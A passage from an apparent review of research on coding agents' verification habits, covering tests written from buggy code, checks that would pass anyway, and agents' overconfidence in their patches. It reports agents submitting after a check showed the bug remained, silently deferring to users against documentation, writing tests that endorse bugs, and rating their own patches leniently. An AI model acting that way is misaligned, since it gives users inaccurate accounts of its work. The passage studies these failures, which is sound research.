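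In a companion test of how models weigh evidence, Zhang and colleagues collected trajectories in which an agent ran a check, saw that the bug was still there, and submitted anyway. They cut each trajectory off just after the failing output and asked other models to continue. These models considered the bug fixed, tried to submit or did nothing useful in between 18.5% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 40.4% (GPT-4o mini) of cases. Nobody had told them that the code was right, so any false confidence came from the earlier work or from their own reading of the output.

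### When the user insists

In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) tested coding agents on small repositories, with a user who insisted on something the documentation contradicted. The experiment covered 14 configurations: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, plus eleven models in the OpenCode harness. Each configuration produced six replies, and a script counted how often the agent went along with the user without mentioning the contradiction.

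Claude Code never went along silently, nor did Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 or Kimi K3 in OpenCode. Codex CLI and Gemini 3.5 Flash in OpenCode did so all six times. In Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.5 Flash did so only three times out of six, which Parikh takes as evidence that the harness affects the behaviour. With so few replies, that difference could easily be due to chance. Six good replies are also weak evidence that an agent is reliable, because one that went along silently a third of the time would still have a 9% chance of producing them.

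The count doesn't measure debugging breadth. An agent that never opened the documentation gets the same score as one that read it, decided to defer to the user, and said nothing. The second agent may be right to follow the user's instruction, but it should still report that the documentation conflicts with it.

How firmly the user speaks probably matters too, though the evidence is mixed. The false expert note influenced Brown and colleagues' judge more when it was worded with certainty. Parikh, however, asked 45 models to endorse one of two reasonable options, such as a name for a cat. Compared with a neutral question, adding "maybe?" raised agreement in every model, while adding "right?" lowered it in many newer ones. Those questions had no correct answer, so it is unclear whether a hesitant diagnosis of a bug would be equally persuasive.

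### The agent's own first guess

It is harder to establish why an agent searched narrowly when researchers haven't planted its initial belief. A difficult bug can lead to both a wrong first guess and a wrong final answer, even if the guess didn't restrict the search.

*DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu et al., 2026) collects 120 real failures from 11 distributed systems, which are programs that run across many machines. The agent receives an incident report, any available logs and the code from before the fix, and must name the code blocks responsible. The best configuration, with GPT-6 Astra, found 72.6% of these blocks.

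Among incidents without a stack trace, which lists the functions running at the time of a crash, GPT-6 Astra found 94.8% of the responsible blocks when the report named the faulty function and 65.6% when it named neither the function nor its file. Naming the faulty function helps, though incidents with vague reports may also be harder in other ways.

A failure report can also mislead agents about where the fault is. In one failure of ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates other distributed programs, the report emphasized the quorum, the group of servers that must agree on a change. Agents often searched only the quorum folder, so no keyword search could find the faulty file, which was in the folder above. In another ZooKeeper failure, agents in both successful and failed runs opened the same log early on. In the successful runs, they searched it for the word "Exception" and found the decisive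 error. In the failed runs, they read particular lines or searched for messages about elections, the process by which the servers choose a leader. Someone who suspects the election code would search for those messages, but they can't reveal a fault elsewhere.

Jiang and colleagues call this tunnel vision, and cite a count of "late recoveries" as evidence. A run counts as a late recovery if none of the files in its final diagnosis were among the first two source files it opened. This happened in 26 of 124 runs, or 21%. The researchers take the low figure to mean that agents rarely revise their first idea. But runs that opened the right file first also lower the figure, even though the agent had no mistake to recover from.

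The name "late recovery" is also misleading, because the final diagnosis can be wrong. Late recoveries made up 9 of the 80 successful runs (11%) and 17 of the 44 unsuccessful ones (39%), so agents that ended with a file they hadn't opened at the start were more likely to fail. In the other 27 unsuccessful runs, the agent ended with a file it had opened at the start. These runs are the best candidates for tunnel vision, although in some of them the agent may have had the right file but the wrong block.

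*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer association in six older open models that diagnosed faults in cloud systems from monitoring alerts. GPT-5 read 3,073 of their trajectories and labelled reasoning errors. A correct diagnosis was at least 15 percentage points less likely when GPT-5 labelled a trajectory with anchoring, which means fixing on one explanation too early, or with failing to drop a claim that later evidence contradicted. This too is only a correlation, and GPT-5 may have missed anchoring more often when the early explanation was right, because no later evidence would have contradicted it.

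### Finding the cause and then rejecting it

A wider search doesn't help if the agent then picks the wrong service. In *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 375 failures that researchers had deliberately caused in three demonstration systems made up of many small services. The agents saw measurements such as memory use and response time but no code, and had to name the faulty service. When Qwen3.7-Plus named the wrong one, it had considered the right one in 84% to 95% of cases, depending on its tools. "Considered" here means only that the service appeared in the model's reasoning or in a tool request.

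One of the tools collects observations that support whatever candidate the agent gives it. When the candidate was wrong, the agent kept it after 83% of calls. Luo and colleagues interpret this as using the tool to confirm a hypothesis instead of testing it. The tool's design contributes, because it can find supporting evidence even for a wrong candidate, particularly when a fault in one service affects its neighbours. The 83% doesn't show that the tool caused agents to keep wrong candidates, because the paper doesn't report how often they did so without it, and they may call it mainly when they have already settled on a candidate.

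The experiment does show what happened when the researchers changed the set of tools. Every configuration in the table below includes diagnostic tools that return a ranked list of suspects. The middle columns give the share of all runs in which the agent dropped a correct top suspect or replaced an incorrect one with the correct one.

| Additional tools | Correct suspect dropped | Wrong suspect corrected | Faulty service named correctly |
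|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 2.7% | 82.8% |
| Access to the raw measurements | 5.8% | 5.3% | 83.6% |
| Analysis of unusual measurements | 9.3% | 3.8% | 78.2% |

The analysis tools gave the agent more to consider and made its answers worse. In one case, the diagnostic tool correctly flagged the login service, which was responding slowly. Another tool then ranked a memory reading from the payment service as the most unusual, and the agent blamed that service instead. When the agent abandoned the suggested service for the one with the most unusual readings, it was right 79% of the time in one system but 5% of the time in the other two. Riddell and colleagues similarly found that withholding alerts about calls between services usually made their models more accurate.

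As in the guessing games, a check helps only if the possible explanations predict different results. In the login example, the slow responses could have come from either a fault in the login service or a problem spreading from payments. Checking whether the login service slowed down first might have shown which explanation was right.

### Correcting a false belief before submission

An experimenter can also remove a false belief that the agent formed itself, instead of planting one. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, using 400 trajectories from four open-weight models on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long programming tasks. These models write out their reasoning before each step. A language model extracted every checkable statement about the task, such as what an existing function returns, and an agent compared each one with the original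 code and documentation.

The average trajectory contained 191 such statements, and at least 9.6% of all statements were false. Most of the false ones were about real functions and files but described their behavior incorrectly. False statements were nearly as common in successful trajectories as in failed ones, and 96.7% of successful trajectories contained at least one. Some did no harm because the patch didn't depend on them, and others because the agent discovered the error in time.

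To find the harmful false statements, two of the researchers divided up the 188 failed patches. For each patch, they wrote an edit that made it pass the tests and meet the requirements, then read the agent's entire reasoning for false statements that could explain the defects they had repaired. They found 182 such statements across 127 of the 188 cases. These made up only about one in 26 of the false statements in the failed trajectories.

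The researchers then replayed each trajectory up to just before submission, and added a user message that corrected one false statement and asked the agent to revise its patch. The agent fixed the defect linked to that statement in 162 of 182 replays (89.0%), usually by changing only a few lines. The two newer models fixed it in every replay.

Only 21 of the 182 replays solved the whole task. One reason is that many patches had other defects. In the 127 failed patches with harmful false statements, the edits linked to those statements accounted for only about 40% of the lines that needed changing. Even correcting all the harmful statements in a trajectory at once rescued only 22 of the 188 failed tasks. In other cases the agent had reasoned correctly and then made a mistake while editing, for example by deleting a function it had meant to move. The hidden tests also missed some of the defects,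 so repairing them didn't change the result.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that a false belief causes a defect, because the researchers changed what the agent believed and the defect then disappeared. But the message also told the agent roughly where to look and, like Cuadron and Gupta's failure message, gave it an extra round of work. Wang and colleagues don't describe a replay with only a neutral request to look again. An extra round alone would probably have repaired far fewer defects, judging by the earlier experiments in which agents reviewed their own patches. The same researchers who identified the false statements also judged whether the defects were gone, which may have inflated the 89% somewhat.

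The replays don't show whether the false beliefs made the agents check less. Individual cases suggest that checking often kept a false belief from doing harm. Qwen3.8-27B assumed that a library treats version 5.4 as equal to 5.4.0, ran a check that failed, and corrected itself. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to stop ordinary users of a web forum from creating certain reserved tags. It considered whether capital letters mattered, wrote "Probably exact" and didn't check. The forum converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so anyone could create the reserved tag "locked" by typing "LOCKED".

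## Tests written from the code they are meant to check

The forum agent never tried the tag "LOCKED". Trying it wouldn't have exposed the bug if the agent had taken the expected answer from its own faulty code.

### The right input with the wrong answer

A function from Apache Commons Lang, a Java library, shows how this happens. StringUtils.equals should report whether two pieces of text have the same contents. Java has several types for text, including the ordinary String and the StringBuilder, which programs use to assemble text piece by piece. The faulty version, slightly simplified, looks like this:

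```java
static boolean equals(CharSequence a, CharSequence b) {
    if (a == null || b == null) return a == b;
    return a.equals(b);
}
```

When the first text is a String, the last line uses String's own comparison, which returns false if the other text is of any other type. The function therefore treats "abc" and a StringBuilder containing "abc" as different. A model that decides to test this pair can write either of two assertions:

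```java
// expected answer taken from the code
assertFalse(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));

// expected answer taken from the specification
assertTrue(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));
```

Both tests use an input that can reveal the bug, but the first passes on the buggy code and will fail once the bug is fixed. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, report that a model wrote the first test after being shown the buggy code. They call such a test misguided, and they call a test effective if, like the second, it fails on the buggy code and passes on the fixed code. The misguidance effect is the tendency of buggy code to produce misguided tests.

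### How often models side with the bug

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, gave 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, short programming problems and asked for tests. When the models saw only the task description, about 72% of their tests were correct. Adding correct code raised this to 74%, and adding incorrect code lowered it to 47%. In a separate comparison on real bugs, the models wrote any correct tests in only 41 of nearly a thousand cases. They detected 13.5% of those 41 bugs when they saw the repaired code and 7.1% when they saw the buggy code.

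To measure how far the models were misled, Huang and colleagues counted every test that passed on the incorrect code. That count is much too broad. Zhao and colleagues found in their own data that 94% of such tests also passed on the fixed code, so they were valid tests that missed the bug.

Their own experiment used 318 faulty methods from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in 17 open-source Java projects. They asked 11 models from 2025 to write tests and ran two of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 13 settings. The prompt contained the method and parts of the surrounding class, but no separate statement of what the method should do.

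| Code in the prompt | Misguided tests | Effective tests |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy version | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Fixed version | 0.46% | 8.51% |

The percentages are small because most tests don't exercise the bug. About 58% of the tests written from buggy code passed on both versions. Among the tests that passed on only one version, 57% passed on the buggy one when the model had been given the buggy code, compared with 5% when it had been given the fixed code.

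Tests that distinguished the two versions were also rarer with the buggy code, at 6.8% of all tests, compared to 9.0% for the fixed code. One likely reason is that a fix often adds a condition that suggests an input to test. For example, a line rejecting negative totals will lead a model to test -1, which nothing in the buggy code suggests. Reading buggy code may therefore narrow the choice of inputs as well as corrupt the expected answers. The fixed code isn't a fair standard for a real tester, though, because it contains the solution.

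The models that wrote the largest number of effective tests from fixed code also wrote the largest number of misguided tests from buggy code. Across the 13 settings, the correlation between the two counts was 0.90. The correlation between the shares, which don't depend on how many tests a model writes, was 0.72. Both counts measure nearly the same skill, because the model has to choose an input on which the two versions differ and correctly predict what the code it was given returns. The resulting test exposes the bug in the other version if the model was given fixed code, and endorses the bug if it was given buggy code. Models that are worse at reading code endorse fewer bugs partly because they make more mistakes about what the code does.

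### Hiding the code from the test writer

Zhao and colleagues then had each model describe in prose what the method was meant to do. They removed the code and asked the model to write tests from the description. They compared this approach with several alternatives. The table gives the average number of methods, out of 318, for which a model wrote at least one misguided or effective test.

| What the model saw when writing tests | Methods with a misguided test | Methods with an effective test |
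|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 62 | 45 |
| Buggy code and the description | 61 | 52 |
| Buggy code, with an instruction to look for bugs first | 66 | 54 |
| Neither code nor description | 29 | 55 |
| Description only | 48 | 73 |
| Description written after looking for bugs | 42 | 87 |

Adding the description to the code changed little, but giving the models the description without the code helped a great deal. Even with neither, the models caught bugs in more methods than they did with the code, relying on the method's name, its parameters and the surrounding class. However, these tests also raised many false alarms. Only 57% of them passed on either version, compared with 81% of the tests written from descriptions.

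The wording of a description can decide whether the model writes effective or misguided tests. One faulty method builds the HTML for a tooltip without escaping special characters in the text. According to the first description, the text passed in "should be properly escaped", which made escaping the caller's job, and the model wrote three misguided tests and no effective ones. The description written after an instruction to look for bugs made escaping the method's job, and the model then wrote five effective tests and no misguided ones.

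Two people read the 318 descriptions that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote after looking for bugs, and judged that 62% stated the correct behaviour and 15% repeated the bug. The model's tests caught the bug in 40% of the methods with a correct description and 17% of the others. A correct description helped considerably, but even then the tests missed most of the bugs.

### Testing before or after the code exists

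A coding agent usually has a request to work from, so it does not have to guess the intended behaviour. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) examines models that had a written task. The researchers collected faulty solutions to problems from three Python benchmarks, dropped any that failed more than half of the reference tests, and kept the hardest remaining fault for each problem. Five models then wrote tests from the task description, the code, or both.

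Adding the code to the description lowered the fault detection rate by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model. The description made little difference once the model had the code. Tests written from both sources detected only about two percentage points more of the faults than tests written from the code alone. Older data from an experiment by Huang and colleagues show the same pattern. When the prompt contained incorrect code, 47% of the tests were correct, whether or not the model also had the task description.

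Konstantinou and colleagues also imitated an ordinary coding session by placing the faulty solution in the conversation as the model's own answer and then asking the model for tests. These tests detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written in a new conversation from the description alone detected 25%. Asking the model to reason step by step or to verify its own tests didn't close the gap when the code was in its context.

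The loss didn't come from less testing. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 4,374 tests from the description alone and 4,516 from the description and code. When asked to verify its tests, it nearly doubled its output but caught no more faults than it did from the description alone. Line coverage, the share of code lines that the tests execute, was almost the same with or without the code.

The tests' inputs don't explain the loss either. The researchers counted a fault as triggered if a test used an input on which the faulty and correct programs gave different outputs, whatever answer the test expected. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the fewest faults, yet they detected the most. The models that saw the code chose inputs that triggered the faults but apparently wrote the wrong expected answers. The researchers infer this from the other measures, as they didn't grade the expected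 answers directly.

The description doesn't have to be very good. On one of the benchmarks, deliberately vague descriptions still beat the combination of description and code by 11 to 14 points. But these were short, basic problems, where a model can often infer what the programmer wants. It would be much harder to infer an unfamiliar company's billing rules from a vague request.

### Coverage, mutants and bugs already present

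Developers often judge tests by their coverage. In the StringUtils example, both assertions execute the faulty line, so they have the same coverage, even though one exposes the bug and the other checks for the faulty result.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) examined this in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, using the same 318 methods and 13 model settings. One of their measures was branch coverage, the share of possible outcomes of the code's conditions that the tests exercise. Across models, branch coverage had a correlation of 0.86 with bug detection when the models wrote tests from fixed code. The correlation was weak for every kind of coverage when they wrote tests from buggy code. Even with fixed code, coverage was a poor indicator of which of a single model's test suites were better.

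Mutation testing has a related limitation. Researchers can score a test suite on mutants only if all its tests pass on the starting code. If that code already contains a bug, they first have to discard any tests that detect it, even though those are the tests they would want to credit.

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, the tests that agents added caught 68.1% of mutants, compared with 77.1% for the benchmark's own tests. The agents' tests also caught 22.7% of the mutants that the benchmark's tests missed, which is good evidence that they are worth keeping. But every patch in the experiment had already passed the benchmark's tests, so an agent that copied its expected answers from the code was usually copying correct ones. These figures therefore measure how well the agents' tests catch bugs introduced later into working code, and probably overstate how well they would catch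 a mistake the agent had just made.

Agents wrote most of these tests after the fix, and few of the tests were recorded first failing and then passing. An agent that writes a test after the fix and sees it pass doesn't know whether the test can detect the reported bug unless it also runs the test on the old code and sees it fail.

### Checks that would have passed anyway

Suppose an agent has to repair a date-formatting routine that mishandles regional settings. It edits the routine and checks that the output is a string. The check passes, but it would also have passed before the edit.

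Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, built software that finds such checks by replaying them. It records each check an agent runs after its first edit, saves the state of the files at that moment, and separates the agent's test files from its changes to the program. It then runs the same check on the original buggy code, the agent's version from that moment and the developers' fix. If the replay on the agent's version gives a different result from the one the agent saw, they exclude the check as unreliable.

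They applied this to 643 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on 110 repair tasks. The table covers the 2,548 checks that passed for the agent and that the software could compare on all three versions.

| On the buggy code | On the developers' fix | What the agent's pass shows | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails | passes | the agent's version differs from the buggy code in a way the fix shares | 39.5% |
| fails | fails | the agent's version differs from the buggy code in a way the fix doesn't share | 14.5% |
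| passes | passes | the edit hasn't broken what the check covers | 44.8% |
| passes | fails | the agent's version keeps behaviour that the fix changes | 1.2% |

The last two rows add up to 46.0%, and none of those checks could have exposed the reported bug. The researchers sent messages designed to improve the agent's checks in about two thirds of the runs, so the share may be higher without them. Among runs without such messages, 23.8% ended with a patch supported only by checks of this kind. On a set of 20 tasks, this happened in 40.5% of runs by GPT-5.6 Terra, a second model, and 18.9% of runs by GPT-5.6 Sol.

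Some of these checks are still useful. A check that passes before and after an edit shows that the edit hasn't broken the behavior being checked, and agents often break working code. But it isn't evidence that the reported bug is gone, which helps explain why passing self-tests was such a poor predictor of passing the hidden tests in the staged and chained tasks.

Only 1.2% of the passing checks expected the original buggy behaviour, probably because the agents had a bug report that described it as wrong. The 14.5% in the second row look more like a new form of the same problem. These checks fail on both the buggy code and the developers' fix but pass on the agent's version, as would happen if the agent had copied the expected answer from its own patch. Some may be harmless, since a bug can have several correct fixes and a check may depend on a detail that only one of them has.

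The quality of the checks was also related to success. When Xu and Wu added check quality to a statistical model containing basic facts about each run, the model's score for distinguishing solved tasks from unsolved ones rose from 0.52 to 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This doesn't prove that better checks cause better patches, because an agent that understands a bug well will both repair it and test for it.

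### Finite-element programs

The finite element method divides a structure into many small pieces to calculate, for example, how it bends. A faulty finite element program can run without errors and produce plausible numbers. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave models 17 finite element coding tasks with detailed specifications. They then studied 249 runs in which an agent tested and submitted a program that an independent evaluation found to be wrong.

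Three language models labelled what had gone wrong with the agents' own checks, and a fourth settled the 145 cases in which their labels differed. A run could have several labels. In 73.1% of the runs, the tests were inadequately configured or covered too little, and in 70.3% the agent relied on generic consistency checks. An example would be checking that the forces in a structure balance, which is also true of many wrong programs' results. In 28.5%, the tests shared an error with the program.

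The first figure was almost guaranteed to be high in a sample of failures, because if an agent's tests pass and its program is wrong, the tests must have missed something. The researchers didn't label successful runs, which may have had equally narrow tests. The 28.5% is more informative because it suggests that most of these agents failed for reasons other than copying a mistake into the tests.

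The study also tested pairs of agents in which one wrote the program and the other tested it and decided when to submit it. The tester had the specification and could run the program, but couldn't read its source code. The best pair had an estimated 88.8% chance of solving a task three times in a row, compared with 78.8% for the best single agent. But the pairs combined Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and neither model worked alone in the experiment, so the improvement may come from stronger models as much as from hiding the code.

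### Confirmation bias or a missing specification

Tests that agree with the code look like confirmation bias, and some evidence supports that reading. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, the models had a description that conflicted with the code, but it seemed to have little effect on their tests. A missing specification can't explain that. A tester who favored neither source would have noticed at least some of the conflicts and written tests that failed.

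Taking expected answers from the code is more defensible in the study by Zhao and colleagues, because the models had no specification to compare the code with. A programmer who asks only for tests of an existing method often wants regression tests, which record the method's current behavior so that later changes don't alter it by accident. For that purpose, the code is the right source of expected answers.

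A model can also copy the code's answer into a test without judging whether it is correct. Following the code to get a result is often easier than deriving the result from a description. Misguided tests made up 3.85% of the total with an instruction to look for bugs first, and 3.84% without it. If trust in the code were the main cause, the instruction should have helped more, although a model may have looked for bugs, found none, and trusted the code even more.

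The researchers also measured the probability that three open models assigned to each test. For misguided tests, each token (a word or part of a word) was about 10% to 17% more probable after the buggy code than after the fixed code. This confirms that the code influences what the model writes next, but it can't show whether that influence comes from a belief that the code is right or from imitation of the code.

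Models can write poor tests even when they haven't seen the code. In a separate part of their study, Hamdi and colleagues asked models to write tests from a specification, without showing them an implementation. Claude Fable 5.1, which was the best at writing the programs, produced tests that accepted correct code and rejected faulty code only 49.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Similarly, in the Python experiment, tests by models that had seen only the description missed three quarters of the faults. Seeing the code made the tests worse, but they would have missed most of the faults without it.

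A test that takes its expected answer from the code can't fail on that code, so its chance of revealing an existing bug, d in the earlier formula, is zero. Copying the answer can still be sensible if the only aim is to write a correct assertion. If the code is right for 90% of inputs and the model's own reading of the specification is right for 80%, the code is the better source. To find bugs, though, the model would do better to take the expected answer from its own reading, despite the lower reliability, and investigate when that answer differs from the code's output.

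## Agents' own confidence and how much they check

A coding agent can be confident in its patch even when no user, note or inherited code suggests that the patch is right. This confidence could let bugs through if agents are surer than their work deserves and run fewer tests as a result. There is good evidence that agents are too sure, but much less evidence that this makes them check less, and many agents keep checking long after their patch is correct.

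### Predicted and actual success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 tasks chosen at random from SWE-bench Pro. For each task, separate agents running on the same model estimated the chance of success. One made its estimate before the work began, using only the task and the repository. Another read the unfinished work at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and a third reviewed the finished patch. These assessors could search and read files but couldn't run code or tests.

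| Average estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Finished patch, told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

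Models reviewing the finished patches overestimated the number of successes by a factor of 2 to 3.5. They were also poor at telling successful patches from failed ones. Given one of each, the GPT reviewer rated the successful patch as more likely to succeed 58% of the time, Claude 55% and Gemini 51%, compared with 50% for guessing. Estimates made before the work began were slightly better at this, at 62%, 64% and 53%, but with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

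If these results are real, seeing a plausible patch may raise a reviewer's confidence more than it helps the reviewer judge whether the patch works. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the assessor estimated a 45% chance of success, because the agent might not find the exact name that the browser's engine uses for the setting. The reviewer of the finished patch thought the logic seemed sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

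Claude's estimated chance of success fell to 17% three quarters of the way through, below its actual success rate, but was 61% for the finished patch. The drop was larger in runs that succeeded (46 points) than in runs that failed (38 points), so the growing doubt didn't help predict failure. Claude may have given lower estimates simply because the patch was unfinished. These swings also make it hard to assign a model a single level of confidence in its work, because its estimate depends so much on what it is shown and asked.

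Other studies have also found that agents are overconfident. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of asking agents for their confidence, and all three overestimated the actual success rate. According to *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), models judge a whole patch unreliably but are much more accurate about a single requirement that a reviewer has challenged. One missed edge case is enough to make a patch fail. A patch that has a 90% chance of meeting each of ten independent requirements has only a 35% chance of meeting them all. An agent could therefore be far too confident in a patch even if its confidence in each part it examines is justified.

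Overconfidence on this scale would make agents test much less if they acted on it. With the values used earlier to show when a test is worth running, an agent that gives its patch a 73% chance of being right should stop after two passing tests, but using the true figure of 35%, it should continue until seven have passed. This calculation assumes that each test catches bugs independently of the others, which is often not true of an agent's own tests.

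### Asking reviewers to find bugs

The table's row for reviewers told to look for bugs comes from what Kaddour and colleagues call adversarial review. The standard prompt asked the reviewer to estimate whether the patch was correct. The adversarial prompt told it to find problems, such as edge cases and gaps, before giving an estimate. With the adversarial prompt, reviewers averaged 23.4 steps instead of 12.7, and the cost per patch rose from $0.23 to $0.52. The share of failed patches that received an estimate of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%.

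In one case, an agent had to make a library catalogue return a new kind of identifier. It added the identifier to a list of fields to fetch, and the standard reviewer gave this one-line change an 85% chance of being correct. The adversarial reviewer followed the data further and saw that a later function would leave the identifier out of the response. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

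Lower estimates don't always come from better reviewing, though. Most of the patches were wrong, so a reviewer could improve its average accuracy by lowering every estimate by the same amount. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell almost equally, by about 12 percentage points for failed patches and 11 for correct ones, and it got no better at telling them apart. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points for failed patches and 8 for correct ones, and Gemini's by 18 and 5. These two models may have found more of the bugs, but neither difference is statistically clear.

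For GPT-5.2-Codex, Kaddour and colleagues got better-calibrated estimates by adjusting the standard reviewer's numbers with a formula. But better calibration doesn't necessarily help in deciding which patches to test further. A reviewer that gave every patch the average pass rate, 35%, would be perfectly calibrated and useless for that decision. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that, for models that write short programs, recalibration greatly reduced the error in the estimated probabilities but added almost no ability to predict which programs would pass. On a scale where 0 is no better than always predicting the average pass rate and 1 is perfect, one model's best score was 0.041.

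The extra steps in adversarial review also involved only reading. A reviewer that could run the code might have gained more from them, but Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers could run tests and were still right only 53% of the time.

### A patch the model has just written

Kaddour and colleagues considered whether agents' favouritism towards their own patches could explain the high estimates. On 25 tasks, GPT's estimates averaged 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's. But Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, at 91% compared with 72% for its own. GPT had solved more tasks, so its higher ratings were partly justified.

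These reviewers all saw the patch in a new conversation, but a coding agent normally judges its work in the conversation where it produced it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether judging in the same conversation makes a model more lenient. They gave models issues from SWE-bench and the relevant files, had them write a patch in one go, and asked them to rate its correctness out of ten. In the neutral version, the patch appeared in a new conversation as part of the user's message. In the other two, the model rated the patch either in the reply where it wrote it or in its next reply.

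In the neutral version, GPT-5's ratings separated its passing patches from its failing ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 (guessing would score 0.5). The score dropped to 0.92 when GPT-5 rated the patch in its next reply and to 0.89 when it did so in the same reply. GPT-5 was more lenient in these cases, mostly toward incorrect patches. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, it scored 0.99 even when the conversation made them look like its own earlier replies.

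The bias therefore seems to arise only when the model wrote the patch and the patch appears as the model's own turn. Just telling a model that it had written a patch made little difference, although this result comes from ratings of security rather than correctness. A team that evaluates a reviewing model on a fixed set of other models' patches would miss this bias.

The near-perfect neutral score is unlikely to carry over to the finished work of coding agents, on which Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers scored between 0.51 and 0.58. One probable reason is that Khullar and colleagues' models wrote their patches without running anything, so some failures may have been easy to spot. A coding agent has usually fixed the bugs it can see by the time it submits. The size of the drop may also differ for coding agents' patches. The experiment can't show whether leniency leads to less checking, because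 the models only gave ratings and had no chance to run another test.

### Agents that keep checking correct patches

If overconfidence determined how much agents check, they should often stop too early. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed about 6,000 recorded runs on SWE-bench Verified to study when agents stop. They saved the patch after each command and scored it with the hidden tests. They counted a self-test only if the agent ran a recognised test runner, such as pytest, after changing the code. Most of their experiments used Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, with its reasoning mode turned off.

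In mini-SWE-agent, a self-test passed in 60% of Qwen3.6-27B's runs. The model then ran 18 more commands on average, mostly further tests, new test scripts and cleanup. These commands accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs, yet in 80% to 87% of the runs the model submitted the patch it already had. In SWE-agent, a harness with its own editing tools and a review step before submission, the work after the first passing self-test accounted for 66% of the cost.

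Yang and colleagues also paused the model at its first passing self-test and asked whether it would submit now. It chose to submit in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases. When it chose to continue, the patch already passed the hidden tests 61% to 72% of the time. Usually the model issued its next checking command instead of answering, which looks more like a routine than a judgment that the patch might be wrong.

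Qwen3.6-27B was also cautious in another test, where a fresh copy saw only the issue, the patch and the passing test, and decided whether to submit. It asked for more work on 160 of the 272 patches that were already correct. These results are hard to reconcile with the reviewers' confidence in the first experiment, but the models and the questions differ. A model could also think a patch is 75% likely to be right and still want another test, a choice the earlier formula would often support.

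*Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) measured the delay from the first patch that passes the hidden tests, whether or not the agent has tested it. It covered five models, including two recent commercial ones, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. The table gives medians for SWE-bench Verified in the OpenHands harness.

| Model | Step with first correct patch | Steps after it | Share of the run |
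|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 30 | 16 | 35% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | 38 | 57 | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9 | 10 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 9 | 6 | 36% |

In the settings where Cim and colleagues classified the later steps, 48% to 63% of those steps were verification. In 1% to 8% of runs that reached a correct patch, the agent later broke the patch and submitted the broken version.

Some of this later work is reasonable, because an agent can only test an edit after making it. The first edit was correct in 38% to 82% of the runs that ever reached a correct patch, so even an agent that checked exactly the right amount would spend steps on a patch that was already correct. The shares also cover only successful runs. An agent can't tell whether it is in one, and the same checks might have caught a mistake in another run.

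Yang and colleagues' data allow a fairer test because they include the runs in which a self-test passed but the hidden tests failed. This happened in about 30% of the runs where a self-test had passed, so an agent has good reason to keep checking after one test passes. Submitting as soon as a self-test passed in mini-SWE-agent would have cut costs by 23.9% to 31%, but it would have lowered the share of tasks solved by 3.9 percentage points on one set of tasks.

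Work after the first passing self-test was more productive in SWE-agent. Over 386 runs, it fixed 24 failing patches and broke 3 correct ones, for a net gain of 21. It made up 59.9% of the total cost, so each additional solved task cost about as much as 11 complete runs. That is expensive for a trivial bug but cheap for one that could take down a payment system. In mini-SWE-agent, by contrast, DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke more patches than it fixed after that point, so it would have solved slightly more tasks by stopping there.

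Three other models, Qwen3-Coder, Gemma-4 and GLM-4.7-Flash, reached a passing test in at most 6% of runs. Some of them checked their work with their own scripts, which Yang and colleagues' main count leaves out, so the low figures don't mean that they didn't check. Still, the figures rule out a general claim that coding agents test too much. These findings contradict the idea that agents stop checking once they feel sure, but they don't show that the extra checks were broad enough.

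### Prompts that raise or lower test writing

Chen and colleagues told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to write new test files, and told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one for each task. The table shows all four models.

| Model | Instruction | Tasks where test writing changed as requested | Tasks solved out of 500 | Input text processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write tests | 93.2% | 359 → 359 | +9.0% |
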